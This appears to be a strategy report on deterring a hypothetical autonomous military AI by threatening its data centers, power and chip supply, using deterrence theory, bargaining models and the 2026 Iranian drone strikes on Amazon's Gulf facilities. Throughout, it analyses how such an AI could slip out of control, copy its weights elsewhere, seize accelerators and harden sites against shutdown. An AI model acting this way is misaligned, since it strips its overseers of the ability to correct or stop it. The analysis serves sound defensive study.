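# Compute, Energy and Infrastructure as Targets for Deterring an Autonomous Military AI

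## The question and the ideas it rests on

An autonomous military AI is an AI system with military functions that plans and acts on goals its own state did not set or can no longer change. No such system exists, but armed forces already use AI on a large scale, and a small literature covers what states could do if one appeared. States might threaten the physical things it runs on, much as they have long threatened one another's cities and armies. A trained model needs computers to run, and those computers need electricity, cooling, network links and, eventually, replacement chips.

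Whether threatening an autonomous military AI's compute, energy or infrastructure could deter it depends on whether the AI would mind the loss and whether the loss would stop it. These two questions are easy to confuse. Cold War strategists drew nearly the same distinction when they wrote about governments, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

### What would count as an autonomous military AI

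The definition depends on who controls the goals, so a weapon can be highly autonomous in its movements and still fall outside it. Many of the cheap attack drones that Iran launched in its 2026 war with the United States navigate on their own but attack on command, according to *Drones Hit Persian Gulf Data Centers*, a news article on Iran's strikes that March. An opponent can shoot such a drone down or deter the government that launched it, but can't deter the drone itself, because it has no aims that a threat could influence.

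A state that fights with the help of AI is another case. The same article describes how Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, helped American forces select more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. It worked within the Maven Smart System, a targeting and logistics system built by Palantir, and human analysts check the output where lives are at stake. The United States government still sets the goals, and an opponent would address its threats to Washington. Threats that states might make against each other's AI projects also fall into this category, because both parties are governments.

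The boundary could be unclear in practice. A system might start under ordinary command and gradually leave it, for example by carrying out only the orders that suited its own plan, or because its operators lost the means to retrain it or shut it down. The words "can no longer change" in the definition cover these cases, which matter because a state could lose control of a system some time before anyone noticed.

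In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, treat an AI outside human control as a new class of threat actor. Defense planning has dealt with states and groups of people, they write, and an AI with different motivations "might be impossible to deter or threaten". Deterrence requires an adversary that can perceive a threat, weigh the consequences and change course, and they doubt that an uncontrolled AI would respond this way. They add that force may lose its effect once the AI can copy itself and secure its own computing or energy. Their argument is brief, with no supporting model or test. It also combines a claim about the AI's motives with a claim about its supplies. The claim about supplies does not address what threats could achieve before the AI has secured them, when infrastructure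 would offer the most leverage.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein considers AI systems that have goals in conflict with those of humans, can anticipate what others will do and plan around it, and have roughly human-level power. He limits the subject to that level of power because much weaker systems would pose little danger and strategy would be pointless against much stronger ones, a case he compares to people stepping on anthills. He also allows for several forms of organization, from one system acting alone to a swarm of identical copies or a coalition of different ones. The form matters for deterrence because a threat has to reach whatever part makes the decisions.

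### Where military AI runs today

Little is public about where military AI runs, but some of it runs in the commercial cloud, on computers that a company owns and rents out. The American armed forces use Amazon Web Services (AWS) to run the unclassified version of Claude and possibly other systems, according to *Drones Hit Persian Gulf Data Centers*. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged two AWS facilities in the United Arab Emirates and one in Bahrain. The strikes disrupted banking, payments and food delivery, but the American military did not disclose whether they affected its own operations. Iran claimed that it hit the Bahrain site to find out what part such centers play in supporting its enemy's military and intelligence work, which, if sincere, suggests that Iran did not already know.

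An "unclassified version" suggests that a classified one runs somewhere else. Governments usually keep secret work on closed networks in their own facilities, and they say little about which models run there or on how many machines. Any outside estimate of how much military AI depends on commercial sites is therefore missing a lot of information.

A third place for computing is aboard vehicles and weapons. A drone that navigates without a pilot carries at least some of its computing with it, so damage to a distant data center would not necessarily bring it down, though it might still prevent the next attack from being planned. An autonomous military AI could well use all three places, with its most demanding work in large data centers and simpler functions at the edge.

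### Deterrence, punishment and denial

Deterrence means persuading an actor not to do something by making it expect to be worse off if it does. The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished it from brute force in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book. Brute force overcomes an opponent's strength regardless of what the opponent wants, so it works on weeds and floods as well as on armies. Coercion, which includes deterrence, works through the opponent's wants and fears and therefore needs a victim with something to lose. Bombing a data center to switch off the AI inside it would be brute force, while threatening to bomb it so that the AI stays within its limits would be deterrence.

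Schelling illustrated the difference with traffic. A bulldozer can force its way through an intersection, while an ordinary driver can only threaten a collision and hope that the other driver values his car. He added that "the threat of pure damage will not work against an unmanned vehicle." This was an aside about cars, and the unmanned vehicle he had in mind could not weigh consequences. An AI that plans ahead could, but the traffic example does not show whether it would count damage to its hardware as a loss.

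The division of deterrence into two kinds goes back to the political scientist Glenn Snyder, whose *Deterrence and Defense* (1961) set out to bring the two ideas in its title into one theory. Lecture notes by Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) give the usual definitions. Deterrence by punishment threatens unacceptable losses after the act, while deterrence by denial convinces the adversary that the act will not succeed at anything near an acceptable cost. The losses threatened by punishment do not depend on whether the act succeeds.

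In Snyder's time, punishment mostly meant nuclear retaliation against the Soviet Union, and denial meant troops who could hold ground in Europe. Aihito Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder’s Deterrence Theory and NATO’s Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, draws a trade-off between them from a 1959 paper by Snyder. Punishment threatens heavy damage, but the damage is unlikely to come because the side making the threat is likely to hesitate. Denial threatens less damage, but that damage is more likely to come and easier for the adversary to calculate. Snyder also conceded that the line between the two is not absolutely sharp.

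Infrastructure illustrates that difficulty because the same strike can serve as punishment or denial, depending on its timing and on what the AI needs for its plan. Suppose states threaten to destroy a group of data centers a week after an attack begins. If the attack is over by then, the threat is punishment, and it deters only an AI that values the data centers or what it could do with them later. If the attack takes a month and needs those data centers throughout, the threat is mainly denial.

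The effect also depends on who suffers the damage and who decides. Schelling recalled that the German raids on London in 1940 were pure violence to Londoners but a cause of inefficiency to Churchill's government, because they disrupted transport and kept people from work. An AI might likewise regard the loss of a data center as a cause of inefficiency.

### What deterrence requires

Strategists usually name capability, credibility and communication as the conditions for success. The threatener must have the means to carry out the threat, and the target must believe the threatener is willing to do so and know which act would trigger it. Even governments do not always meet these conditions. In *The Art of Commitment*, a later chapter of the same book, Schelling observed that states have bluffed, and have also made sincere threats and then changed their minds when the time came to act. He described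 the trouble Western diplomats had in getting threats through to Mohammad Mossadegh, Iran's prime minister in the early 1950s. He concluded that a threat cannot work on someone who cannot hear it, cannot understand it or cannot control himself.

The fourth condition is assurance, a credible promise that the target will not be struck if it complies. Without this promise, the target gains nothing by restraint. Schelling thought assurance was as necessary as the threat, though he noted that it can be implicit.

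The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, gives a longer list in *Refining MAIM* (2025). The essay names seven conditions and applies them to threats between the United States and China. Three concern the red line, the limit whose crossing triggers the response. The deterred party must be unable to commit the unwanted act without crossing it, the other side must be able to monitor it, and both must understand where it lies. Two more restate capability and will. The sixth is that the threatened loss exceeds the expected gain, and the seventh is that the deterred party responds to losses and gains at all.

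The conditions about monitoring and responsiveness look hardest to meet with an autonomous military AI. Human observers may be unable to tell preparation for an attack from ordinary computing. A threat also would not prevent a strike that began with a software fault. In *When Is Deterrence Necessary?* (2009), the political scientist Gary Schaub notes that American military doctrine assumes the acts to be deterred come from deliberate decisions, and sets aside automatic responses and accidents. An autonomous military AI is by definition able to plan, which partly meets the responsiveness condition, but a system can plan well and still give no weight to the particular losses that humans threaten.

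### The choice as an inequality

Schaub describes the adversary's choice as a comparison of expected values, in which it weighs each outcome by its probability. It compares the expected value of defiance with that of compliance, and the threat succeeds if defiance comes out lower. A denial threat reduces the benefits of defiance, and a punishment threat raises its costs. For an AI the comparison can take this form. The AI acts if

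p × V − q × L > U

where p is its chance of success, V the gain from success, q the chance that punishment follows, L the loss that punishment would bring, and U its payoff from holding back. All five are the AI's own estimates and valuations. A threat that humans fully intend to carry out has no effect on q if the AI thinks they are bluffing.

This example uses V = 100, U = 40, p = 0.7, q = 0.5 and L = 40. These numbers, and the variations on them below, are invented only to show the arithmetic.

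| Case | p × V | q × L | Value of acting | Result when U = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: p = 0.7, q = 0.5 | 70 | 20 | 50 | The AI acts |
| Denial cuts p to 0.5 | 50 | 20 | 30 | The AI holds back |
| Punishment lifts q to 0.8 | 70 | 32 | 38 | The AI holds back |

Denial alone deters once p falls below 0.6, and punishment alone deters once q rises above 0.75. Raising the penalty L above 60 at the original q would also deter. Weaker measures can work in combination. Denial that lowers p only to 0.65 leaves acting worth 45, and punishment that raises q only to 0.7 leaves it worth 42, so neither deters alone. Together they reduce the value of acting to 37, and the AI holds back.

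The right-hand side, U, matters as much as the left. At the starting point, the AI would also hold back if it valued restraint at more than 50. Assurance affects U because an AI that expects strikes whatever it does will place little value on restraint.

An older formula, which Yamashita takes from the political scientist Alexander George, has less room for these effects. In George's formula, deterrence is likely to succeed when p(C + R) > (1 − p)B, where p is the probability of retaliation, C the aggressor's cost, R the damage it expects to suffer and B its benefit. Because the formula uses a single probability, the aggressor either suffers retaliation or enjoys its gain, but not both. That fits a case in which retaliation undoes the attack, but not an AI that might succeed and then lose its data centers, an outcome that the inequality with separate p and q allows. George's formula also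 leaves out the value of restraint, in effect setting it at zero.

The inequality also simplifies. It treats punishment as the only loss from a failed attempt. It assumes that the AI cares only about average outcomes, although a cautious AI might refuse a gamble that is favorable on average and a reckless one might take a gamble that is not. The second and third rows of the table may also be hard to separate with real targets, since a single strike can change both p and q × L.

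### What kinds of evidence exist

Nobody can observe whether a threat deters an AI that does not exist, so the evidence is indirect. Formal models, such as the inequality above, show what follows from stated assumptions and which assumptions matter most. Goldstein's paper uses a model in which two parties can either divide resources peacefully or fight over them and suffer losses. He argues that humans and AI systems would find it unusually hard to agree on who would win or to trust each other's promises. This is a reason to expect problems with credibility and assurance, but it cannot establish what any actual system would value.

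Past bombing campaigns against power, transport or factories can show how much damage they did, how fast the attacked side repaired it and whether its government gave way. The findings on damage and repair apply to an AI better than the political ones, because the governments had populations to feed and leaders who feared for their lives.

Attacks on data centers and power grids are more relevant, but there are few of them and the operators disclose little. In March 2026, drone strikes interrupted a commercial cloud service. Within days Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions, which suggests that an AI with access to spare machines elsewhere might do the same. The known disruptions were to civilian services such as banking and ride sharing, and the episode is weak evidence of how a system that had prepared for the attack would fare.

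Desk studies use published figures to work out what inputs a data center or chip plant needs and how long it could run without them. They are most reliable for existing equipment that its makers describe openly, and least reliable for secret facilities. Forecasts are the only source on some points, such as when robots might maintain power stations without human help. They are informed judgments about technology that nobody has built, and forecasters who study the same trends can differ by decades.

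## What it means for an AI to depend on something

An AI depends on a supply if losing that supply would reduce or end its ability to act. This includes both the electricity a data center draws every second and a factory that might make its replacement chips in five years. States could threaten either, but losing the electricity would matter much more to an AI in the middle of an attack.

Emerson (1962), in the sociology paper *Power-Dependence Relations*, proposed that A's dependence on B rises with how much A wants something that B can grant or deny, and falls with how easily A can get it elsewhere. B's power over A equals A's dependence on B. Emerson was writing about people and groups, but two of his points also apply to an AI. Dependence is relative to goals, so an AI that wants only to hold its position needs less than one that wants to expand. Dependence can also be mutual, so a state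 that relies on an AI for its air defense gives the AI some power over it.

The evidence on dependence comes from formal models, research on economic pressure between states, and histories of blockade, all of which need some adapting before they apply to an AI.

### Four questions about any dependency

Four questions help distinguish a strong dependency from a weak one: whether the AI needs the supply to act now or only to grow, how long it can last without the supply, whether it can use something else, and who controls the supply.

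Broadberry and Harrison (2025), in *Do Economic Warfare and Sanctions Work?*, review three centuries of cases and find that an attack on an economy weakens future fighting power, because today's forces already exist. They describe the losses of the Second World War as a series of stages, from factories bombed or never built, through halted production and weapons lost on the way to the front, to losses on the battlefield. An AI could suffer losses at similar stages, from the plants that would make its next generation of machines to the machines it is already running. If it expected to win within weeks, a threat to those plants could deter it only as punishment.

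Given enough time, a supply that the AI needs only for growth becomes one that it needs to keep going, because equipment wears out. How much time depends on the AI's buffer. If it holds a stock S of some supply, uses c per day and still receives r per day from other sources, its buffer time in days is

S / (c − r)

as long as c is larger than r. With an invented stock of 1,200 units and use of 100 a day, the AI lasts 12 days. A second source that provides 50 units a day stretches this to 24 days. If the AI then cuts its own use to 50, it never runs out. Estimates that assume normal use will therefore tend to be too short, since an AI under pressure could drop its less important work.

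How much a supply cutoff affects the AI depends on how long its buffer lasts compared with the time it needs to find a replacement and the length of its plan. If the buffer lasts 12 days and finding a replacement takes 30, the AI faces 18 days without the supply. If its plan takes only 10 days, however, the plan would be over before the shortage began.

Planners have often overestimated how hard it is to find substitutes. A commentary on the economics site VoxEU describes models that ruled out substitution and so predicted that losing one "essential" good, such as ball bearings or oil, would cripple a whole economy. The economist Mancur Olson asked in 1963 why Britain, which relied heavily on imported food, came through the Napoleonic War and both world wars without famine. In the First World War, according to Broadberry and Harrison, Britain economized on shipping, consumed less of what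 it had to import, and grew more food at home. An AI might similarly keep its most important functions running on whatever power or hardware remained.

Substitutes for advanced chips can be expensive to adopt. Switching to a different chip may require new software and retrained engineers even when a comparable chip exists, as *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out. A supplier's power therefore depends on switching costs, inventories and the time it takes to build new capacity, as well as on market share. An AI that writes software quickly might have much lower switching costs than a human company, but it would still have to wait for new factories to be built.

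Control over what an AI depends on is often divided among countries and companies. The United States has many of the leading chip designers and cloud companies, but it relies heavily on Asian firms for fabrication and memory. A government that wanted to cut off an AI's supply of chips might need several other governments to cooperate, and a company or a foreign ministry might make the final decision.

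### Withholding a supply and destroying what the AI holds

Humans can deprive an AI of something by withholding it or by damaging what the AI already has. Broadberry and Harrison draw a similar line between sanctions, which impose economic losses by peaceful means, and economic warfare, which uses armed force against an economy.

Withholding supplies affects only future deliveries, so an export ban on accelerators leaves the AI with all those it already owns. Only a supplier can withhold, and the AI has time to adjust while its buffer lasts. But a supplier can resume deliveries quickly if the AI complies, which makes a promise of relief easier to believe.

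Any state that can reach a target can destroy it, even if that state never supplied the AI. Destruction can also remove the stocks that the buffer depends on. But nobody can undo it quickly, and a state that has destroyed a data center can no longer influence the AI by threatening that data center.

In practice, withholding may need to be backed by force. Broadberry and Harrison find that sanctions and economic warfare worked best alongside fighting power, whether used or credibly threatened, and were ineffective without it. A state that stopped selling electricity to an AI would achieve little if the AI could take over the power station. Threats can also provoke escalation, as in some of the historical cases, where a government that saw sanctions as a danger to its existence responded with more violence. An AI that expected to lose everything it ran on might likewise act while it still could.

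### Mohseni's model of leverage

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) gives a formal account of when humans would stay at least as well off as they were before AI if the AI did not care about them at all. The account has separate terms for withholding and destroying.

Humans and the AI divide one unit of resources, with humans getting a share x and the AI keeping 1 − x. Capability, κ, is how much the AI achieves toward its own goals with each unit of resources. Independence, θ, is the fraction of its productivity that the AI would keep without human help, from 0 if it can do nothing alone to 1 if it doesn't need humans. The AI reaches full productivity only if humans receive at least a share x̄, which supports the human labor, institutions and infrastructure it uses. The damage from conflict, γ, is how much humans can harm the AI if the two sides fail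 to agree, as a fraction of what the AI could produce with all the resources and full human help.

Another quantity, x_h, is the share of resources that keeps humans as well off as they were before AI. It can be less than 1 because AI makes resources more productive in human hands. Mohseni sets that productivity, s, at 1 before AI and models human well-being as 1 − e^(−sx), where x is the human share of resources. Humans had all the resources before AI, so sx was 1. They are equally well off afterward when sx is again 1, so x_h = 1/s.

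Now suppose the AI refuses to share. It keeps all the resources but produces only κθ, and humans then do damage worth γκ, which leaves it with κ(θ − γ). If it agrees to leave humans a share x that is at least x̄, it produces κ(1 − x). The AI prefers the agreement if

κ(1 − x) > κ(θ − γ)

Capability cancels, and the condition becomes

x < 1 − θ + γ

The right-hand side is the most the AI would be willing to give up, and it represents human leverage. Withholding contributes 1 − θ of this leverage, and doing damage contributes γ. An AI that does not care about humans will leave them as well off as before only if 1 − θ + γ is greater than x_h.

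x̄ must also be below 1 − θ + γ to guarantee that an acceptable division exists. Otherwise the AI would rather run at reduced productivity than pay for human labor, and the threat of damage alone would have to protect the human share. Mohseni also assumes that γ is no larger than θ, since humans can't destroy more than the AI would produce alone.

This example uses s = 5, so x_h is 0.2. Independence is 0.9 in every row, and x̄ is 0.05, as in Mohseni's illustrations. Only the first two rows have the same capability.

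| Capability κ | Damage humans can do | γ | 1 − θ + γ | AI's output if it refuses | AI's output if humans get 0.2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 90 | 80 | The AI refuses |
| 100 | 15 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 75 | 80 | The AI shares |
| 1,000 | 15 | 0.015 | 0.115 | 885 | 800 | The AI refuses |

In the first row, dependence alone isn't enough, because human help is worth only a tenth of the AI's output and humans need a fifth of the resources. In the second, a threat of damage makes up the difference. In the third, capability has grown tenfold while the damage humans can do has stayed the same, so the threat no longer makes up the difference. Humans would have to be able to do more than 100 units of damage, up from slightly more than 10.

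The second row is the closest to deterrence. The AI gets 80, but it could get 90 if humans were unable to hurt it. Mohseni does not count this as mutualism, because the AI would do better without humans. The AI would also have a continuing reason to remove the threat, for instance by hardening its data centers.

Humans may not get an acceptable division even when one exists. An AI with enough bargaining power can push the human share down to whatever keeps its human suppliers working or whatever humans could secure without a deal. Mohseni sampled 16,384 parameter combinations with the threat of damage set to zero. An arrangement that benefited both sides was possible in 62.3 percent of them, but they reached one in only 36.8 percent. These figures depend on the parameter ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities.

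### Why a replaceable supplier has no leverage

Mohseni also considers what happens when humans, treated so far as a single party, are instead several identical groups that can each provide what the AI needs. If one group asks for more than it would have without a deal, another can win the sale by asking for slightly less. The undercutting continues until no supplier gets more than it would have had anyway. This holds however badly the AI needs the supply, because a supplier's leverage depends on whether the AI needs that supplier in particular.

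Withholding a resource gives leverage only if its supply has a chokepoint. The chokepoint can be a single supplier, or a group that jointly controls the supply and stops its members from providing it on their own. Emerson listed forming a coalition as one way the weaker side of a relationship can restore its position.

Political scientists reach a similar conclusion about states. *Hosting is not capturing* (2026), which draws on the work of Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, argues that a foreign power has a chokepoint if it controls a country's only channel for money, energy or information, but that nobody has one if the country can use several channels.

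In real markets, a supplier's power is more a matter of degree. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, argue that this power rises steeply as a supplier approaches complete control. A supplier with 95 percent of an input can impose almost any terms, while at 85 percent the customer has enough alternative supply to resist. They estimate that a rival provider with even 10 percent of the market can protect a medium-sized economy from much of the pressure. Their account differs from Mohseni's partly because the identical suppliers in Mohseni's model can each meet the AI's whole demand. A minor supplier could do the same for a small AI, but an AI that used a large part of the world's accelerators would still need its main supplier.

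Clayton and colleagues add that threats are stronger when one country controls several inputs and can withhold them together. They also describe how customers respond by reducing their dependence. Russia built up its own payment system after 2014, which helped blunt the financial sanctions of 2022, and Chinese firms responded to American semiconductor controls by doing more domestic research. They advise powerful states to credibly limit their coercion so that others have less reason to look for alternatives. An AI that faced frequent threats to its chips or power would have the same reason to look for alternatives.

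The undercutting argument applies to supplies but not to strikes. One seller can undermine an embargo that all the others observe, whereas one state can damage a data center even if every other state refuses to help. Substitutes still weaken a strike, because an AI with spare data centers loses only part of its capacity when one goes down. Other states could also help it rebuild.

Chokepoints may also benefit some people more than others. In one of Mohseni's computed examples, 5 percent of the population controls what the AI depends on. This group stays as well off as it was before AI, even without any goodwill from the AI, until the AI's independence reaches 0.92. Everyone else needs the AI to care about them considerably to stay as well off, even at an independence of 0.5. The gap follows from Mohseni's assumption that the rest of the population has less bargaining power and more to lose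 from a conflict, but a few states or companies could well be in the first group's position.

### How far the model applies to a military AI

Mohseni assumes, but does not derive, that an AI becomes more independent as it becomes more capable. This would be true if robots could run the whole supply chain for computing. But if new tasks for humans kept appearing, the assumption could be false, and the AI might depend on humans indefinitely.

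The fall in γ is more doubtful when the threat is against infrastructure. Capability in the model is output per unit of resources, so an AI that lost 15 percent of its resources in a strike would lose 15 units when κ is 100 and about 150 when κ is 1,000. γ would stay at 0.15, and the AI in the third row of the table would share after all. The tenfold example holds only if humans become less able to reach the AI's resources as it grows more capable, perhaps because it hides or defends them better. That is plausible, but the model does not address concealment or air defense.

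The model does not include time, so it is hard to express a dependency that takes effect only after a long buffer of supplies runs out. An AI with a month of supplies might have an independence of 0.95 during that month and 0.4 a year later. With x_h at 0.2 and no threat of damage, humans would have too little leverage over an AI that cared only about the first month, but plenty over one that planned for years. Mohseni separately considers an AI whose power grows between two periods, where the problem is whether the AI can commit to later terms.

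Most of the results also treat the AI as one party. Competition among several AIs for human help would raise the human share, but never above 1 − θ. That limit is 0.1 when independence is 0.9, half of what humans need in the example. Copies of one model might not compete at all. Mohseni also considers a mixed population, where variants that leave humans nothing keep more resources. These variants spread faster unless the expected penalty (the chance of detection times the fraction of resources lost) is at least as large as the share that well-behaved variants give up. If that share is 0.2 and monitors catch half of the offenders, each one caught would have to lose at least 40 percent of its resources. A strike on a data center that all the variants share would also hurt the well-behaved ones, so it would give no variant a reason to comply.

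The largest gap in Mohseni's model is that it covers the division of resources but not the decision to attack. An AI could deny humans their old standard of living without ever using force, for example by outbidding them for land and energy. Fear for its data centers could also keep it from attacking while humans still grew steadily poorer. Goldstein's bargaining model is closer to the military question because it compares a peaceful division with war. The two-player game in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) is also closer.

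In that game, the AI's incentive to fight is the value it expects from confrontation minus the value it expects from avoiding it. If the difference is zero or more, the game has no peaceful equilibrium, meaning no peaceful pair of choices that neither side would want to change alone. If it is negative, peace is an equilibrium, but so is a conflict in which each side attacks because it expects the other to. A threat to infrastructure would lower the value of confrontation and make peace possible. However, visible preparations to strike the AI's data centers could raise the incentive again by leading it to expect an imminent human attack.

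## Data centers

A data center stores an AI's weights and houses the accelerators that run them. A strike on it removes computing capacity, because accelerators can't be copied. Anyone with access can copy the weights to another site in advance, so the strike removes the AI itself only if no other copy survives.

### Copies and capacity

Weights take up little room compared with the machines that run them. A model with a trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) fills one terabyte if each is stored in one byte. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer it in about 13 minutes. The weights change only when somebody trains the model further, so a backup stays current until then.

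An AI's working records, such as its plans, the messages between its copies and its information about enemy forces, are harder to protect because they could change every minute. The AI would have to keep sending updates to another site. If it restarted from old records, it would have the same abilities but might not know how far its attack had progressed.

How much destroying data centers disrupts an AI's plan depends on how many accelerators the AI can spare or replace, as well as on the number of sites destroyed. Suppose the AI runs 1,000 copies on 16,000 accelerators, spread evenly over ten sites. Destroying four sites leaves 9,600 accelerators, enough for 600 copies. If the plan needs only 500 copies at once, the AI can continue, and attackers would have to destroy six sites to stop it from running that many. If the AI can seize 6,400 accelerators elsewhere after losing four sites, it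 returns to full strength as soon as it has loaded its weights onto them.

### Training and inference

Training a large model depends on a few places much more than running it does. Thousands of accelerators work on the same model in parallel and constantly exchange their results. Developers can split a training run between sites, but Clubic's *Guerre en Iran*, a French news article, explains that moving the machines apart slows these exchanges, so the same budget buys less useful computing and training takes longer.

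Inference is easier to divide among sites than training. The accelerators that run one copy of a model need fast links to each other, but different copies can work in different cities and exchange only messages. Total power demand can still be large, though it does not all have to be in one place. *Data Center Warfare*, a June 2026 Modern War Institute article by Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars of the US Naval War College, puts the power for serving a model to its users at about half that of a training facility.

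A strike on the largest sites would harm training most. An AI that expected to win within weeks could go that long without training, unless it had to retrain itself to deal with unexpected defenses. An AI that planned over years would lose its main way of improving, so it might value these sites highly.

### How concentrated large AI computing is

The best public figures for data center power capacity are estimates that Epoch AI, a research organization, makes from satellite images, permits and company statements. In November 2026, its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, first at about 1,037 megawatts (MW). SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, which had led in September, was second at about 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene was third at about 824 MW. For comparison, the city of San Diego uses about 800 MW on average.

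These figures cover computing hardware but not cooling. Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the order of the top two could easily be wrong. The growth is clearer. Epoch AI calculates that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the largest site now under construction should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028.

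Even so, no single site holds much of the world's AI computing capacity. Epoch measures capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. In late March 2026, New Carlisle had about 690,000 of them, or about 3.4 percent of the world total of 20.2 million given in *Largest AI Data Center*, Epoch's notes to the series. All the sites Epoch tracked had 5.2 million, or 26 percent. If attackers had destroyed all of these sites, about 15 million would have remained, most of them probably in smaller data centers.

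Data centers are more concentrated by owner than by location. Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own most of the sites on Epoch's list. A government with authority over these companies could order them to switch off accelerators that it would never bomb, as long as the companies still controlled their machines.

### How much computing the AI would need

By a rough estimate, an AI's footprint could be small. If one copy of the model needs 16 accelerators, and each accelerator draws 1.5 kilowatts including its share of cooling, a thousand copies need 16,000 accelerators and 24 megawatts.

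The power figure agrees with two published ones. Modern War Institute gives 150,000 MW for a cluster of 100,000 accelerators. This must be a slip for 150 MW, or 1.5 kW each. Globaia's published copy of Epoch's data includes a site with a peak of 17.3 MW for 11,470 H100-equivalents, also about 1.5 kW each. Newer chips do more computing for the same power. Epoch expected Colossus 2 to reach about 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026. At 946 MW, that is less than 0.9 kW each before cooling.

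| Copies running | Accelerators | Power, with cooling | Compared with Colossus 2 (946 MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 16,000 | 24 MW | 2.5 percent |
| 10,000 | 160,000 | 240 MW | 25 percent |
| 100,000 | 1.6 million | 2,400 MW | 2.5 times |

The last column slightly overstates the AI's share, because the 946 MW leaves out cooling. With Epoch's usual 40 percent allowance added, Colossus 2 would need about 1,320 MW in total, and a thousand copies would use 1.8 percent of that.

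The result depends heavily on the two assumptions about the AI. If each copy needed 64 accelerators, a thousand copies would draw 96 MW. Nobody knows how many copies a military campaign would take, and one copy can handle many tasks at once. A thousand copies would fit into a fairly ordinary data center, since Modern War Institute puts the demand of a traditional one at 20 MW or more. Many older buildings, however, would need new power and cooling equipment to hold so many accelerators. Destroying the world's ten largest sites might not affect such an AI at all. An AI that needed 100,000 copies would be more exposed because no existing site could hold it, but it would still use only about 8 percent of the world's accelerators.

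### The strikes of 2026

Evidence about real attacks on data centers comes mainly from the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on February 28, 2026. On the morning of March 1, drones struck three AWS sites in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain. No country had deliberately attacked commercial data centers in wartime before, according to Georgia Tech's *Why Iran Targeted Amazon Data Centers*, an analysis by a doctoral researcher in international security.

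Amazon divides each region into availability zones, which are separate sites with their own power, cooling and network links, so that customers can spread their work over several and keep running if a building is lost. The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reports that the drones hit two of the three zones in the UAE and that one zone in Bahrain had a long power outage. Amazon described structural damage, interrupted power and water damage from putting out the fires.

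Whether Iran meant to hit the data center in Bahrain is disputed. Its Revolutionary Guard claimed the attacks, but Amazon reported a drone strike close to the building, and *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defense institute RUSI, attributes the damage to debris from a strike nearby. The Guard may have claimed a hit it had not planned. Because Iran's drones had been fairly precise and a data center is a large target, RUSI considers it highly likely that Iran hit the UAE sites deliberately.

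Amazon at first confirmed that about 60 of its services were down or disrupted. Free Press Journal's *Iran Hits Amazon Web Services Building In Bahrain* later reported more than 109 in the UAE region alone. The ride-hailing platform Careem, an affected customer, moved its systems to another region overnight and announced a full recovery the next day, according to Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu*.

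The buildings themselves had not recovered by late October. Drone activity disrupted the Bahrain region again in late March, and in April a second zone there failed, which took the whole region offline. At the end of April, Amazon expected repairs to take several more months. Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026) reports that on September 15 Amazon announced it could not recover data that customers had kept only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. Most customers had already moved by that date. The damage in Bahrain had spread over several zones and exceeded what the design could withstand.

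Figures for the services restored are less certain. *İran, BAE ve Bahreyn'deki Amazon merkezini vurmuştu*, an article by the Iranian outlet ABNA that cites the Wall Street Journal, reports that five of more than 130 services had been restored in the UAE and five of more than 140 in Bahrain. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) confirms that service was still unavailable in Bahrain and parts of the UAE in late October, almost eight months after the first strikes. Amazon has promised its next report on Bahrain for early 2027.

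On March 11 a missile, apparently American or Israeli, also hit a data center in Tehran belonging to Iran's state-run Bank Sepah. Georgia Tech cites a Jerusalem Post report for this, and much less is public about the damage there than about Amazon's losses.

Iran went on to threaten other sites. In late March the Revolutionary Guard named 18 companies as potential targets, including several large American technology firms and G42, an Emirati AI company. In early April it claimed to have hit an Oracle data center in Dubai. That month Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, the first part of a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The video showed a map of the supposed location, captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight", according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times.

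In July the Guard announced that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central infrastructure in Bahrain. Altawell (2026), in *Iran’s IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, could not verify the claim, and Amazon's cloud service there had already been offline since April. In October the speaker of Iran's parliament warned governments and investors in the region not to give land, energy or money to AI companies that helped Iran's enemies.

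### What the strikes imply for an AI

A few hits put large facilities out of action for most of a year. Iran launched thousands of missiles and drones at the UAE and Bahrain, and defenders intercepted the great majority. Georgia Tech counts only four that struck data centers, and suggests that Iran may have picked them as easy targets because they were large, fairly fragile and had no air defenses of their own. New attacks then interrupted repairs, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz made it harder to bring in heavy electrical and cooling equipment. An AI whose plan took less than a year would have to treat such a site as lost.

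Careem's overnight move shows how quickly work can leave a damaged site, but Careem had help from a provider that wanted to keep its business and had room in other regions. An autonomous military AI would need large numbers of accelerators, which are scarcer than ordinary servers, and their owners could switch them off or refuse to rent them to it. Iran hit one provider's sites in two small countries, whereas a coalition acting against an AI might attack or shut down sites in many countries on the same day. Nobody has tested how well any system would cope with that.

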